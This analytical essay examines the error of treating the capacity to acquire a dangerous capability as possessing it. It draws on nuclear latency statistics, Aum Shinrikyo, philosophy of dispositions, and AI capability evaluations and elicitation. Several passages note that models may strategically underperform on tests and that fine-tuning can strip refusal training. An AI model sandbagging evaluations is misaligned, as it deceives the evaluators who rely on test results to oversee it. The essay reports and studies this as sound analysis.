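# When the capacity to acquire a dangerous capability is taken for having it

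## Having a capability and being able to get one

*Possession* of a capability means being able to use it now, without first acquiring anything essential. A country that owns a nuclear bomb has possession because it can set the bomb off today. *Latent capacity* means lacking a capability but being able to acquire it with means within reach. A country that has enriched uranium, an enrichment plant and capable engineers, but no bomb, has latent capacity and might be able to set off a bomb within months. *Conversion* refers to the steps, time and resources needed to turn latent capacity into possession.

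People who assess threats sometimes mistake the ability to acquire a capability for the capability itself. They find uranium and engineers and report a bomb, or they find that an artificial intelligence (AI) model could learn to break into computer networks with a little more training and report that it already can. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) defines nuclear latency narrowly, as a working capability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two routes to the explosive material of a bomb. By that definition, 32 states have had nuclear latency at some point, but only ten have ever obtained nuclear weapons. An observer who took this capability for a bomb would have been wrong about at least 22 countries.

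### From no route to use

The nuclear literature distinguishes the stages most finely. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, start with strict *latency*, in which a country has built up advanced nuclear technology for other purposes and has no plan to make a weapon. This can happen because so much of the equipment is *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses. A *hedging* state has deliberately acquired the relevant capabilities but is holding back for now. A *threshold state* could have at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Once a country has made the cores and the other components, Levite and Dalton regard it as past the threshold, even if it hasn't assembled them. Analysts call such a country a screwdriver's turn away from a weapon, since assembly would take hours or days. The remaining stages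 are possession and use.

A country's distance from a bomb and its intentions both change along this series, but not necessarily together. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014) summarises a workshop whose participants recognised that latency in itself reveals nothing about intentions. Intentions matter a great deal for predicting what a country will do next, but they do not determine whether it has a bomb now. Latent, hedging and threshold states all lack a bomb and could get one.

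The distance between being able to get a nuclear weapon and having one is also hard to measure. Levite and Dalton list five areas of work: fissile material, the warhead around it, a delivery vehicle, the military arrangements for keeping and firing the weapon, and a policy to direct it all. Progress across these areas is often uneven. A country may have plenty of near-weapons-grade uranium but be well behind on the warhead, or have good missiles and nothing to put on them. The term "latent capacity" is also useful only with a time limit. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan reviews an influential 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, who estimated that a country with no nuclear infrastructure would need at least six years to build a bomb. Sagan thinks that figure is too low, but even if it were doubled, nearly every country would have a latent capacity of some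 sort.

Latent capability is harder to judge in armed groups than in states. The participants in Pilat's workshop discussed whether companies and other non-state actors could have latent nuclear capability at all, and reached no consensus. Much depends on what counts as within reach. A state can mine, enrich and build on its own territory, whereas a group without territory would have to buy or steal most of what it needs, so its capacity depends on whether suppliers are willing to sell and how well others secure their materials. A group that has good instructions but cannot get the ingredients has only one of the things it needs.

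The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers make an AI model. The model is a computer program built as a network of simple processing units. Its *parameters* are the numbers that determine how strongly the units act on one another, and so what output the model gives for a given input. In *training*, the program works through a very large stock of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its performance. The first round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples, which changes the parameters again. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with stronger models. Developers then wrap the model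 in software, called a *harness*, that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a task.

Turning a model's latent capacity into a capability may take only a short round of fine-tuning, or a better harness with no new training. The developer, a customer, or anyone who has downloaded a model with public parameters usually does this, rather than the model itself. The line between latent capacity and possession is also harder to draw than it is for bombs. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two effects of further training. Training may only make a model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce within a practical number of attempts, or it may expand what the model can reach. In the first case the model was already close to having the capability, while in the second it had at most a latent capacity.

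The example for the state is a nuclear weapon, for the armed group a chemical weapon, and for the model an intrusion into a computer network. The stages are roughly as follows.

| Stage | State | Armed group | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route (within the period in question) | Has no fissile material and no plant that could make it in time | Has no chemist, no supplier and no money to find them | Would still fail after any affordable training and with any available tools |
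| Latent capacity | Has the uranium, the plant and the engineers | Has a chemist and a willing supplier, and has bought nothing | Fails now, but would succeed after training on data that someone could gather |
| Partial conversion | Has weapons-grade material and an unfinished warhead | Has the ingredients and cannot yet make the agent | Manages some of the steps, or the whole task once in many attempts |
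| Possession | Has a working device | Has a usable stock | Completes the task dependably with the tools it has |
| Use | Detonates it | Releases it | Breaks into a real network |

### The inference and its missing premise

The step from capacity to possession has this form:

1. The actor has the means.
2. Those means suffice for the capability.
3. Therefore the actor has the capability.

The argument sounds valid because "suffice" has two senses. Means can suffice for *acquiring* a capability, as flour, an oven and a baker suffice for having bread by the evening, or they can suffice for *exercising* it as things stand. In the first sense, both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, just as the baker doesn't yet have bread. In the second sense, the conclusion follows, but only because step 2 already contains the disputed claim. People who make the argument tend to leave out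 a premise it needs, which is that the means have already been converted into the capability, or that conversion is so quick and certain that it makes no practical difference.

Being able to get a weapon is sometimes almost the same as having one. If a country stores the cores and the other components together, it is reasonable to ask whether they have been assembled, but hardly anyone would plan a war around the answer. When a country is further from a finished weapon, the claim that it as good as has one needs evidence, because the remaining work can be large. Robert Harney and colleagues, in a 2006 study that Sagan also reviews, listed 196 tasks between a stock of uranium concentrate and a first uranium weapon. They put the earliest completion of six weapons at about 338 weeks under normal conditions and 260 weeks in a crash programme. Sagan warns against relying on these figures because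 they assume American habits of testing and safety, which a hurried government could skip, and American organisational competence, which it might lack. He concludes that no general measure of latency is likely to work, because countries that start from the same technical point will take different lengths of time. This is a good reason to ask how long each country would need rather than assume it would need no time.

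Step 1 can also fail. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, told its general conference that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, adding the condition "if they have the required fissile material". Sagan traced the remark through later documents. In 2005 Greenpeace announced that 35 to 40 countries had "the capability of building atomic weapons in several months", and attributed this to ElBaradei. Two years later an Austrian government statement replaced know-how with "technical capability". Know-how is one of the means of producing a weapon, but the statement no longer mentioned fissile material, which is the hardest of the other means to get.

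### What an intelligence estimate claims

Claims about other countries' weapons mostly reach governments as intelligence estimates, which are analysts' judgments about things they cannot establish for certain. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2012) gives the state of Iran's nuclear programme as an example. A correct answer exists, but analysts lack access to the officials and buildings they would need to find it. The most authoritative American estimates are National Intelligence Estimates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, one or more analysts draft each one to agreed terms of reference, and senior officials from all the intelligence agencies then coordinate the text. Agencies that disagree may add their own view. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons included a dissenting view in a two-paragraph text box.

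The wording follows rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for the American agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties each expression of likelihood to a range. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, "likely" 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgment is, and analysts may not put a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood. The standards also require analysts to distinguish their information from their assumptions and judgments. They must state an assumption openly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges an important gap in what they know, and the premise about conversion is such an assumption.

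On this scale, an analyst can write that a country is very unlikely to have a bomb but almost certain to be able to build one within a year. The two judgments are compatible, but a reader who remembers only the second won't know how likely the country is to have a bomb now.

A government that puts the chance of a hidden bomb at one in ten may have excellent reasons to plan as if the bomb existed, since the harm would be so great, but it has no reason to announce that the bomb exists. Whether a state has a bomb is a factual question to be judged on the evidence. Whether to treat the state as if it had one also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in either direction. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two ways people mishandle such judgments. In consequence neglect, they focus on how probable something is and give too little weight to how bad it would be, and in probability neglect they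 do the reverse. A recommendation to plan for the bomb can be sound even when the probability is low, and accepting it is not evidence that the bomb exists.

The capacity to build a weapon can itself have some of the weapon's deterrent effect. ElBaradei, quoted in War on the Rocks, said in 2004 that a smart country would develop only the capability, "and that is the best deterrence". Pilat found the case for deterrence without actual forces unconvincing as a basis for disarmament. But if neighbours do change their plans because of what a country could build, as several governments have with Iran, they are not making a factual mistake. Some AI developers made a similar decision in 2025. They released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, though they had not established that the models would.

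### Capability evaluations and the opposite error

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* assesses an AI model roughly as an estimate assesses a country, with the advantage that the testers can examine the model directly. They give the model tasks relevant to a serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and score the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the subjects to evaluate, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. It treats the model's *propensity* to use a capability as something to assess separately.

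The score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or fine-tuning. Testers who put little into elicitation will see little capability. For this reason, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, says more bluntly that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the performance is a claim about a test configuration.

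The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed test that a model could not acquire the capability. That doesn't follow, for two reasons. First, the model may already have been able to do the task, and the testers failed to elicit that ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls a developer's evaluation a lower bound, which an outsider with a better harness or more computing power can exceed. It also notes that models can underperform strategically on such tests. Second, even a genuine failure is weak evidence about what the model could do after training on a thousand well-chosen examples, unless the testers tried that too. The *Singapore Consensus* concedes that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

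Successful test results also call for some caution, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A model that succeeds in a test can do at least that much under test conditions, but it may be able to do less against a defended network.

People have also misjudged countries because expected signs of capability were missing. Sagan examined a data set that scored countries' nuclear capability by indicators such as car manufacture and nitric acid production. For 2001, it ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea, which tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

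## What it means to have an ability

We say that people "can" do something when they have learned to do it, and also when they could learn it. "A bright six-year-old can play chess" may mean that the child knows the rules, or only that she would pick them up quickly. Aristotle found the same ambiguity in Greek while explaining how perception works. He distinguished three senses in which we call a person "a knower". We may mean only that the person is human, since humans are the sort of creature that acquires knowledge. We may mean that the person has learned grammar and could use it at will if nothing outside interfered. Or we may mean that the person is using it now to recognise a particular letter as an A.

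Aristotle counted both an untaught person and a grammarian who is not using his knowledge as potential knowers, and he remarked that the two conditions had no separate names. Later writers call them *first potentiality* and *second potentiality*, which closely match latent capacity and possession. The untaught person has to change, through instruction, before knowing any grammar. The grammarian doesn't change in that way when he starts to parse a sentence, and Aristotle thought it absurd to say that a builder is altered whenever he uses his skill. We can therefore ask whether any actor with a supposed capability would have to change before it could act. A country with a bomb in storage would not, but a country with only an enrichment plant would still have much to build. An AI model's parameters normally stay the same while it works on a task and change when someone fine-tunes it.

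First potentiality is a very weak condition, because every human being meets it. (Sagan similarly complains that nearly every country has some latent capacity if there is no time limit.) A later idea takes into account how far something is from having an ability. In 1933 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad wrote about the orders of *dispositions*, which are properties like fragility or solubility that show themselves only under certain conditions. Magnetised iron has the power to attract other iron. Unmagnetised iron lacks that power but has a second-order power to acquire it. There can be higher orders too. If chemists need *n* steps to turn coal tar into an artificial silk, the coal tar has the silk's first-order powers only at order *n* + 1.

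Counting orders shows that "it could acquire the power" is a different claim from "it has the power", however small *n* is. But it's a poor measure of how far away the power is, since a step that takes an afternoon counts the same as one that takes three years.

### General and specific abilities

A person can have a skill and still be unable to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. She has the *specific ability* to serve when she is on the service line with a ball and a racket, because every condition for serving is in place. When she is miles from a court and has no racket, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the *general ability*, since she still has her training. A beginner on the same service line with the same racket has neither ability.

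Countries with nuclear know-how but no fissile material, the ones ElBaradei had in mind in 2004, are like the player without a racket. In one sense they can make a bomb. But whether a country has a nuclear weapon is a question about a specific ability, and showing that it has the general ability doesn't settle it. Claims about AI models usually concern general ability. A model that reliably writes working attack code in a laboratory has a general ability, and it keeps that ability when a company deploys it without a network connection. "It has the capability" can therefore be true of the model in a sense in which it would be false of the country, so comparisons between the two need some care.

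### The conditional analysis and the dead wire

Philosophers have long tried to define ability by what would happen if someone tried to do something. Under the *conditional analysis*, the version discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This fits many ordinary cases and explains how people can have abilities they aren't using.

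The idea that having an ability means you would succeed if you tried has well-known counterexamples. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose, so he seems to lack the ability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, so it's false that she would have succeeded if she tried, yet she surely has the ability to sink such putts. Romy Jaster's account handles the golfer by requiring only that a person succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. Testers do something similar when they run a model on the same kind of task many times and report how often it succeeds.

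The most important counterexample for latent capacity came from C. B. Martin in 1994. It concerns dispositions, which philosophers had assumed could be analyzed in a similar way. On that analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, which he called an electro-fink, that detects any conductor touching the wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire passes the test, but it is dead until something touches it. Martin also supposed that the machine could run on a reverse cycle, in which it makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact. That wire fails the test although it was live until then. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, takes Martin to have shown that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

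Calling a country with latent capacity a nuclear power is the same kind of mistake as calling the dead wire live. It may be true that a government would use a nuclear weapon within a year of deciding to, even if it has none now, because the decision would start the work of building one. An armed group may have a supplier who would deliver a chemical agent as soon as the group committed to an attack. A developer may retrain a model each time it fails a test, until it passes. In each case, the attempt or test produces the ability it was supposed to reveal.

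It is still useful to know that touching the wire would make it live, because anyone deciding whether to touch it should treat it as live already. But if an electrician wrote in the maintenance log that the wire was live, the entry would be false. Similarly, a government can plan for a neighbour getting a bomb without claiming that the neighbour already has one.

The reverse cycle corresponds to a model that underperforms strategically whenever it is under test.

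Place (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, objected that Martin's argument depends on a mistaken view of the form of causal conditionals. Choi and Gundersen have each defended the simple analysis against counterexamples like Martin's, but *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defences fail for similar reasons. Others have complained that instantaneous machines are too fantastic to prove anything. David Lewis answered this complaint in *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) by pointing out that the machine only has to be quick. For example, electrocution takes a certain current for a certain time, so an ordinary circuit breaker that trips early enough prevents it, even though the live wire was dangerous when the person touched it.

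### Lewis's repair

Lewis wanted to keep the idea that a disposition involves a conditional, and to fix the conditional so that the wire comes out right. He called a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish on being put to the test, and he applied the same word to the lack of a disposition when the test would end the lack. On his repaired analysis, a glass is fragile if it meets all of these conditions:

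1. Before anyone strikes it, the glass has some intrinsic property, which Lewis labels B. "Intrinsic" means that the property belongs to the glass itself and not to its surroundings.
2. If someone struck the glass, and it kept B for as long as breaking takes, the glass would break.
3. The blow and B would together cause the breaking.
4. B is everything that the glass itself has to contribute. If the glass would first have to gain some further property, B isn't enough.

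The dead wire fails at the start because before contact it has no property that would make current flow. The live wire on the reverse cycle passes because it has such a property, and current would flow if the wire kept it.

The fourth condition handles a case that closely resembles a half-finished weapons programme. Lewis describes a glass that has only one of the two properties it needs in order to break. A blow would immediately give it the other, and it would break. The property it already has would be one of the causes of the breaking, so without the fourth condition the glass would count as fragile, though it seems not to be. Similarly, weapons-grade uranium would be one of the causes of any explosion a country eventually produced, but a country that has the uranium and no warhead still lacks something the explosion requires.

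Lewis also considered a shorter repair, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while its intrinsic character stayed exactly the same. He rejected it because such a glass could not bend or vibrate, and so could never break. The analysis therefore has to hold the basis of the response fixed and let other things vary. In an AI model, the parameters are the natural thing to hold fixed, since the calculations that use them differ with every input.

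Lewis illustrates the requirement that B be intrinsic with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, because he has a very large brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Lewis insists that the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother. By the same reasoning, a country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons doesn't have nuclear weapons, though attacking it may be just as unwise.

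The repair works best where the missing piece would come from outside. An armed group would have to get its chemical agent from a supplier, and a model would have to get its new parameters from someone who trains it. A state that can build everything itself is a harder case. Its plants and engineers are part of it, and together with a decision to go ahead they might be a complete cause of a nuclear explosion a year later. Lewis's analysis then seems to imply that the state is disposed to set off a bomb within a year of deciding to. That is correct and doesn't count against the analysis, because this is a different disposition from being able to set one off when the order comes. Which of the two an estimate describes depends on the trigger and response it specifies, including the time between them.

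But time alone doesn't distinguish having a capability from being able to acquire it. Lewis notes that a disposition may take time to manifest, as when tiny cracks accumulate before something breaks. The owner of a finished missile has it even if crews need several hours to fuel it, whereas bomb components that technicians could assemble in an hour are, strictly, not yet a bomb.

Several philosophers have since tried to explain abilities as dispositions of this sort, so that having an ability means being disposed to do the thing when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) found in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that some problems of the old conditional analysis return. Lehrer's example of the man with the red sweets shows why that might happen. Lewis's repair concerns what would happen if someone tried, but the man in the example cannot try.

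### A capability in a model

Writing about AI often lists what models can do without explaining what would make such claims true. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) offers an explanation based on the conditional analysis of ability. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

The word "tries" is in quotation marks because the account doesn't need models to have intentions. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test. The output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and gets 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the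 answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the user had first told the model to answer 57 to everything, it would still give the right sum, but it wouldn't be adding, because it would go on giving 57 after the numbers changed.

The same test identifies more realistic cases of accidental success. An early language model called BERT scored well on standard tests of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers found that much of this success came from simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. Another group found that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 had largely memorised a data set used to test causal reasoning. A high score can therefore overstate a capability even when no one has retrained the model.

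Reliability matters because almost anything can succeed once by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks each word fragment at random from a vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct answer to any question. If the vocabulary has 50,000 fragments, the chance of producing a particular ten-fragment answer is about one in 10<sup>47</sup>, and nobody would describe the program as capable of answering the question.

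On Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has a capability if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing among likely outputs, and any software that filters or acts on them. The tester should look for the conditions that suit each model best, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and judge the rest. If a model refuses 95 requests out of 100 and answers the other five correctly, it succeeds on 5 percent of requests and 100 percent of attempts. On this definition the second figure bears on capability, but five attempts are weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

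They count a model as the same only if its architecture (the arrangement of its processing units) and its parameters are unchanged, and they treat everything else as background. This choice is partly a convention, and they accept that very elaborate software around a model may amount to a new model. The rule matters for latent capacity because fine-tuning changes the parameters and so produces a different model, whose success does not count as a success by the original.

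The rule does much the same for a model as Lewis's conditions do for a glass. The parameters that produce the success must be there from the start. Retraining changes the parameters, so someone who argues that a model has a capability because it would succeed after retraining is describing a different model.

The definition is more permissive about prompts. Suppose a model fails at a task when asked plainly, but succeeds when the prompt includes a long manual on how to do it. Its parameters haven't changed and it is really attempting the task, so there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds, and the definition appears to credit it with the capability. Lewis thought a poison should be carefully defined as something that kills if swallowed *without its antidote*, and that this correction concerned what we mean by "poison", not what a disposition is. Similarly, a careful report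 would state that the model can do the task with the manual, and leave open whether it can do it without.

### An ability that retraining uncovers

The hardest case for this way of thinking is a model that has an ability but is prevented from showing it. Philosophers call this *masking*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging. The packaging would keep the glass from breaking if someone struck it, but the glass is no less fragile. A content filter can mask a model's ability in the same way. If a filter blocked every harmful output, then on Harding and Sharadin's view the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but lack the ability as deployed.

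A filter sits outside the model, and its operator can switch it off. Developers also train models to refuse, which changes the model's parameters. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this leaves most capabilities intact and mainly reduces how often the model tries to use them. Their reasons are that it changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, that a little fine-tuning undoes it, and that suitable prompts get round it.

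If a prompt gets past the model's refusal, and the model tries the harmful task and succeeds, then it had the capability. But suppose the model refuses under every prompt anyone could write, and a short round of fine-tuning then produces a model that does the task well. Did the original model have the capability?

Lewis's repair doesn't settle this as it stands. The original model may well contain the knowledge on which the later success depends, but it also contains a tendency to refuse, so it would refuse a request even if it kept all the knowledge. On a strict reading, then, it isn't disposed to do the task on request. One could say, following the example of the poison, that it is disposed to do the task on request in the absence of the refusal. But an antidote is a separate substance from the poison, whereas the tendency to refuse and the knowledge share one set of parameters. Removing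 the refusal by retraining, to see what remains, would produce what Harding and Sharadin count as another model.

They discuss almost exactly this case and concede that it is awkward for them. It seems natural to say that perfect refusal training would have removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, which would put it in the same position as Lehrer's man with the sweets. They suggest that their account could borrow an amendment from work on human ability, which requires that the agent have some action practically available to it and that trying this action would lead it to do the thing in question. For a model that produces text, they would measure availability by the probability that it produces words that carry out the action. Perfect refusal would bring that probability to zero, so the model would lack the ability.

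The amended answer seems better for claims about what a model can do now. A perfectly masked model can't exercise the capability, so it doesn't possess it. This is still a special case of latent capacity, because someone would only have to remove an obstacle, not teach the model anything. The distinction may matter little from day to day for a company that keeps the parameters to itself. Once others can download the parameters, they can remove the obstacle, so the original model's inability to do the task gives only short-lived protection.

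A tester can rarely tell whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught it, because successful performance looks the same either way. Researchers have begun to study the difference by hiding abilities in models. Harding and Sharadin propose, as a rule of thumb, that if a model learns a task with very little computing power relative to its original training, this is *indirect* evidence that it already had the ability. They add that the amount of computing power needed might measure how hard the ability was to bring out, but they leave that for future work.

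Their caution about "indirect" is sensible. A small amount of fine-tuning would be enough if the model already had the ability but refused to use it, and also if the model lacked the ability but could learn it easily because it already knew most of what the task required. Lewis's fourth condition distinguishes these cases in principle, since in the second the original model lacked something it needed. In practice, a tester would have to find out what the parameters contained before fine-tuning, and the amount of fine-tuning indicates that only roughly.

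## What evidence of capacity proves, and when it justifies acting

Proof that a country can enrich uranium makes it more likely that it has a bomb, but doesn't establish that it does. How much more likely depends on how common the capacity is among countries that have a bomb, compared with countries that don't. If nearly every country could enrich uranium, an analyst who found an enrichment plant would learn almost nothing about whether that country had a bomb.

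The *likelihood ratio* expresses this comparison as the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. To take the evidence into account, an analyst multiplies the *odds* of the claim (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) by this ratio. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

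### How far capacity raises the odds of a bomb

Whitlark and Mehta count 32 countries that have ever had nuclear latency and 10 that have ever had the bomb, which is enough for a rough calculation. All 10 are among the 32, and the world has 195 countries. Suppose an analyst picks a country at random and learns only that it is one of the 32.

1. All 10 countries that got the bomb had the capacity, so the probability of capacity given a bomb is 1.
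2. Of the 185 countries that never got the bomb, 22 had the capacity, so the probability of capacity without a bomb is 22/185, or about 0.12.
3. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 22/185, which is about 8.4.
4. Before learning about the capacity, the analyst should put the odds of a bomb at 10 to 185, a probability of about 5 percent.
5. Multiplying those odds by 8.4 gives 10 to 22, a probability of about 31 percent.

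Capacity is strong evidence of a bomb, since it makes one six times as probable. But a country with the capacity is still more than twice as likely to lack the bomb as to have it. A lack of capacity is much more conclusive, since on these figures none of the 163 countries without it ever got a bomb.

The same figures suggest that evidence of intent does not settle the matter. Whitlark and Mehta report that five of the 32 countries with the capacity never had a weapons programme and that 17 had one at some point but never got a bomb. That leaves 10 that succeeded, or 37 percent of the 27 countries that had both the capacity and a programme at some time. Learning about the programme raises the probability of getting a bomb only from 31 to 37 percent.

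These percentages pool every year since the start of the nuclear age, so they give the chance that a country which *ever* had the capacity *ever* had the bomb, whereas an intelligence estimate is about a particular date. According to Sagan, South Africa, one of the ten, built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s, but in 2002 it still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under international inspection. South Africa counts in the pooled figures as a country with both the capacity and a bomb, although it had no bomb in 2002.

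Pooling also hides the years before a first weapon. A country that runs an enrichment plant for ten years and then builds a bomb enters the table as a single case of capacity with possession, but anyone who said it had a bomb during those ten years would have been wrong. A count by country and year would be better. The result could be above or below 31 percent, because it would also include the years after a country gets the bomb, and countries usually keep it for a long time.

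Analysts also choose to study countries that have enemies or secret sites, where the starting odds of a bomb are higher. But the ratio of 8.4 may be too high for these countries. Whitlark and Mehta found that rivalries and alliances explain why countries acquire the capacity better than energy needs do. The capacity is therefore probably more common among countries with serious rivals, even those without a bomb, which makes it weaker evidence of a bomb.

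The choice of indicator also matters. Richard Stoll's index, which Sagan criticises, credited 48 states with a latent nuclear weapons capability in 1992. It measured factors such as industrial production and experience with research reactors, and assumed that any state could buy uranium. Even if a list of that length had included all ten countries that ever got the bomb, they would have made up only 21 percent of it. Stoll's index left out North Korea, which later got the bomb.

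### More proof of the same thing

Once analysts know that a country has an enrichment plant, further proof of the plant barely changes the probability that it has a bomb. Suppose they already have reliable satellite photographs, and then an engineer defects and describes the same building. The defector's account is about as likely whether or not the country has built a weapon, so its likelihood ratio, given what the analysts already know, is close to 1, and the probability should stay at about 31 percent.

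An analyst can easily count the same evidence more than once when reports arrive separately. If an analyst treated three reports of the same plant as independent and multiplied the odds of a bomb by 8.4 each time, the probability of a bomb would come out at 97 percent, even though nobody had reported anything except a plant. A thick file on a country's capacity can have much the same effect on a reader who does no arithmetic.

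To justify raising the probability, analysts need evidence that they would expect to see if conversion had taken place but not otherwise. Work on a warhead's explosives, or military units training to store and guard warheads, would be more relevant than another photograph of the enrichment plant. If such an observation were five times as likely with a bomb as without one, it would raise the probability from 31 to 69 percent. More detail about the plant may still help show how quickly the country could produce material, but that mostly bears on what the country could do next.

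### Why estimates overrate conversion

A bomb programme must succeed at many steps, so its overall chance of success is lower than its chance at any one of them. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, all ten succeed only 35 percent of the time. With the 196 tasks that Harney and colleagues listed for a first uranium weapon, even a 99 percent chance at each would give only a 14 percent chance of completing them all without a failure. People usually conclude that such a project is feasible because each step is.

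Simply multiplying the probabilities of each step can understate a programme's chance of success. A team that fails at a step can often try again, so the failure delays the programme without ending it. The steps aren't independent, because the skill and money that get a team through one step help with the next. Countries can also get outside help, and according to Sagan every nuclear-armed state has had some. These are good reasons to look at how often real programmes have succeeded.

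Sagan reproduces figures from a 2005 report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which counted failed and abandoned efforts as well as successful ones. Of 18 countries interested in enriching uranium with centrifuges, seven produced more than gram quantities, and production took 14 years on average. Thirteen of 19 succeeded in separating plutonium from used fuel. None of the 14 interested in laser enrichment succeeded. Some of these countries may have lost interest rather than failed, and Sagan warns that such averages mix very different countries and periods. The figures also cover only the production of fissile material, not the later work of building a warhead.

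Estimates also tend to leave out *tacit knowledge*, skill people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, drew on the history of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes to argue that collecting the right information and expertise doesn't guarantee a weapon. Success also depends on how managers organise the work and on whether people can learn from one another, which secrecy makes harder.

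Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them, and they then needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to local conditions. The final weapon differed from the original. The factory's staff were state employees with official support, and an outside observer would probably have thought they had everything they needed.

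Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees with analysts who expect AI models to supply the missing skill by giving step-by-step instructions and helping users who get stuck. She argues that a novice can't tell when such advice is wrong, and that even correct advice doesn't give anyone laboratory skills. She also complains that assessments tend to look only at an agent's design and ignore production, stabilisation and delivery. Her historical cases come from programmes that had no AI tools, so they show what an AI model would have to replace, but not whether it could. She recommends finding out by observing what scientists can do with AI tools and where they get stuck.

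### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had earlier tried to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed these efforts with the help of former members, some of whom they interviewed in prison. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, summarises the results. (He worked on the early stages of the project himself.)

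By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult built large fermenters, and Danzig estimates that it produced about 450 metric tons of a liquid it hoped contained botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. In 1990 members sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament.

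Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. The liquid had no effect on the mice the cult tested it on, or on a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. A second effort, with anthrax, also seems to have harmed no one. The cult had probably obtained only a harmless strain that laboratories use for vaccines.

An outside analyst who knew about the money, the scientists, the fermenters and the tons of product could easily have reported that the cult had a biological weapon. Bleek thinks several causes would each have been enough to make the cult fail. If it had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had managed that, its crude sprayers would have infected few people other than its own members. Because removing one obstacle would have left the others in place, multiplying the chances of success at each step gives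 a low overall chance.

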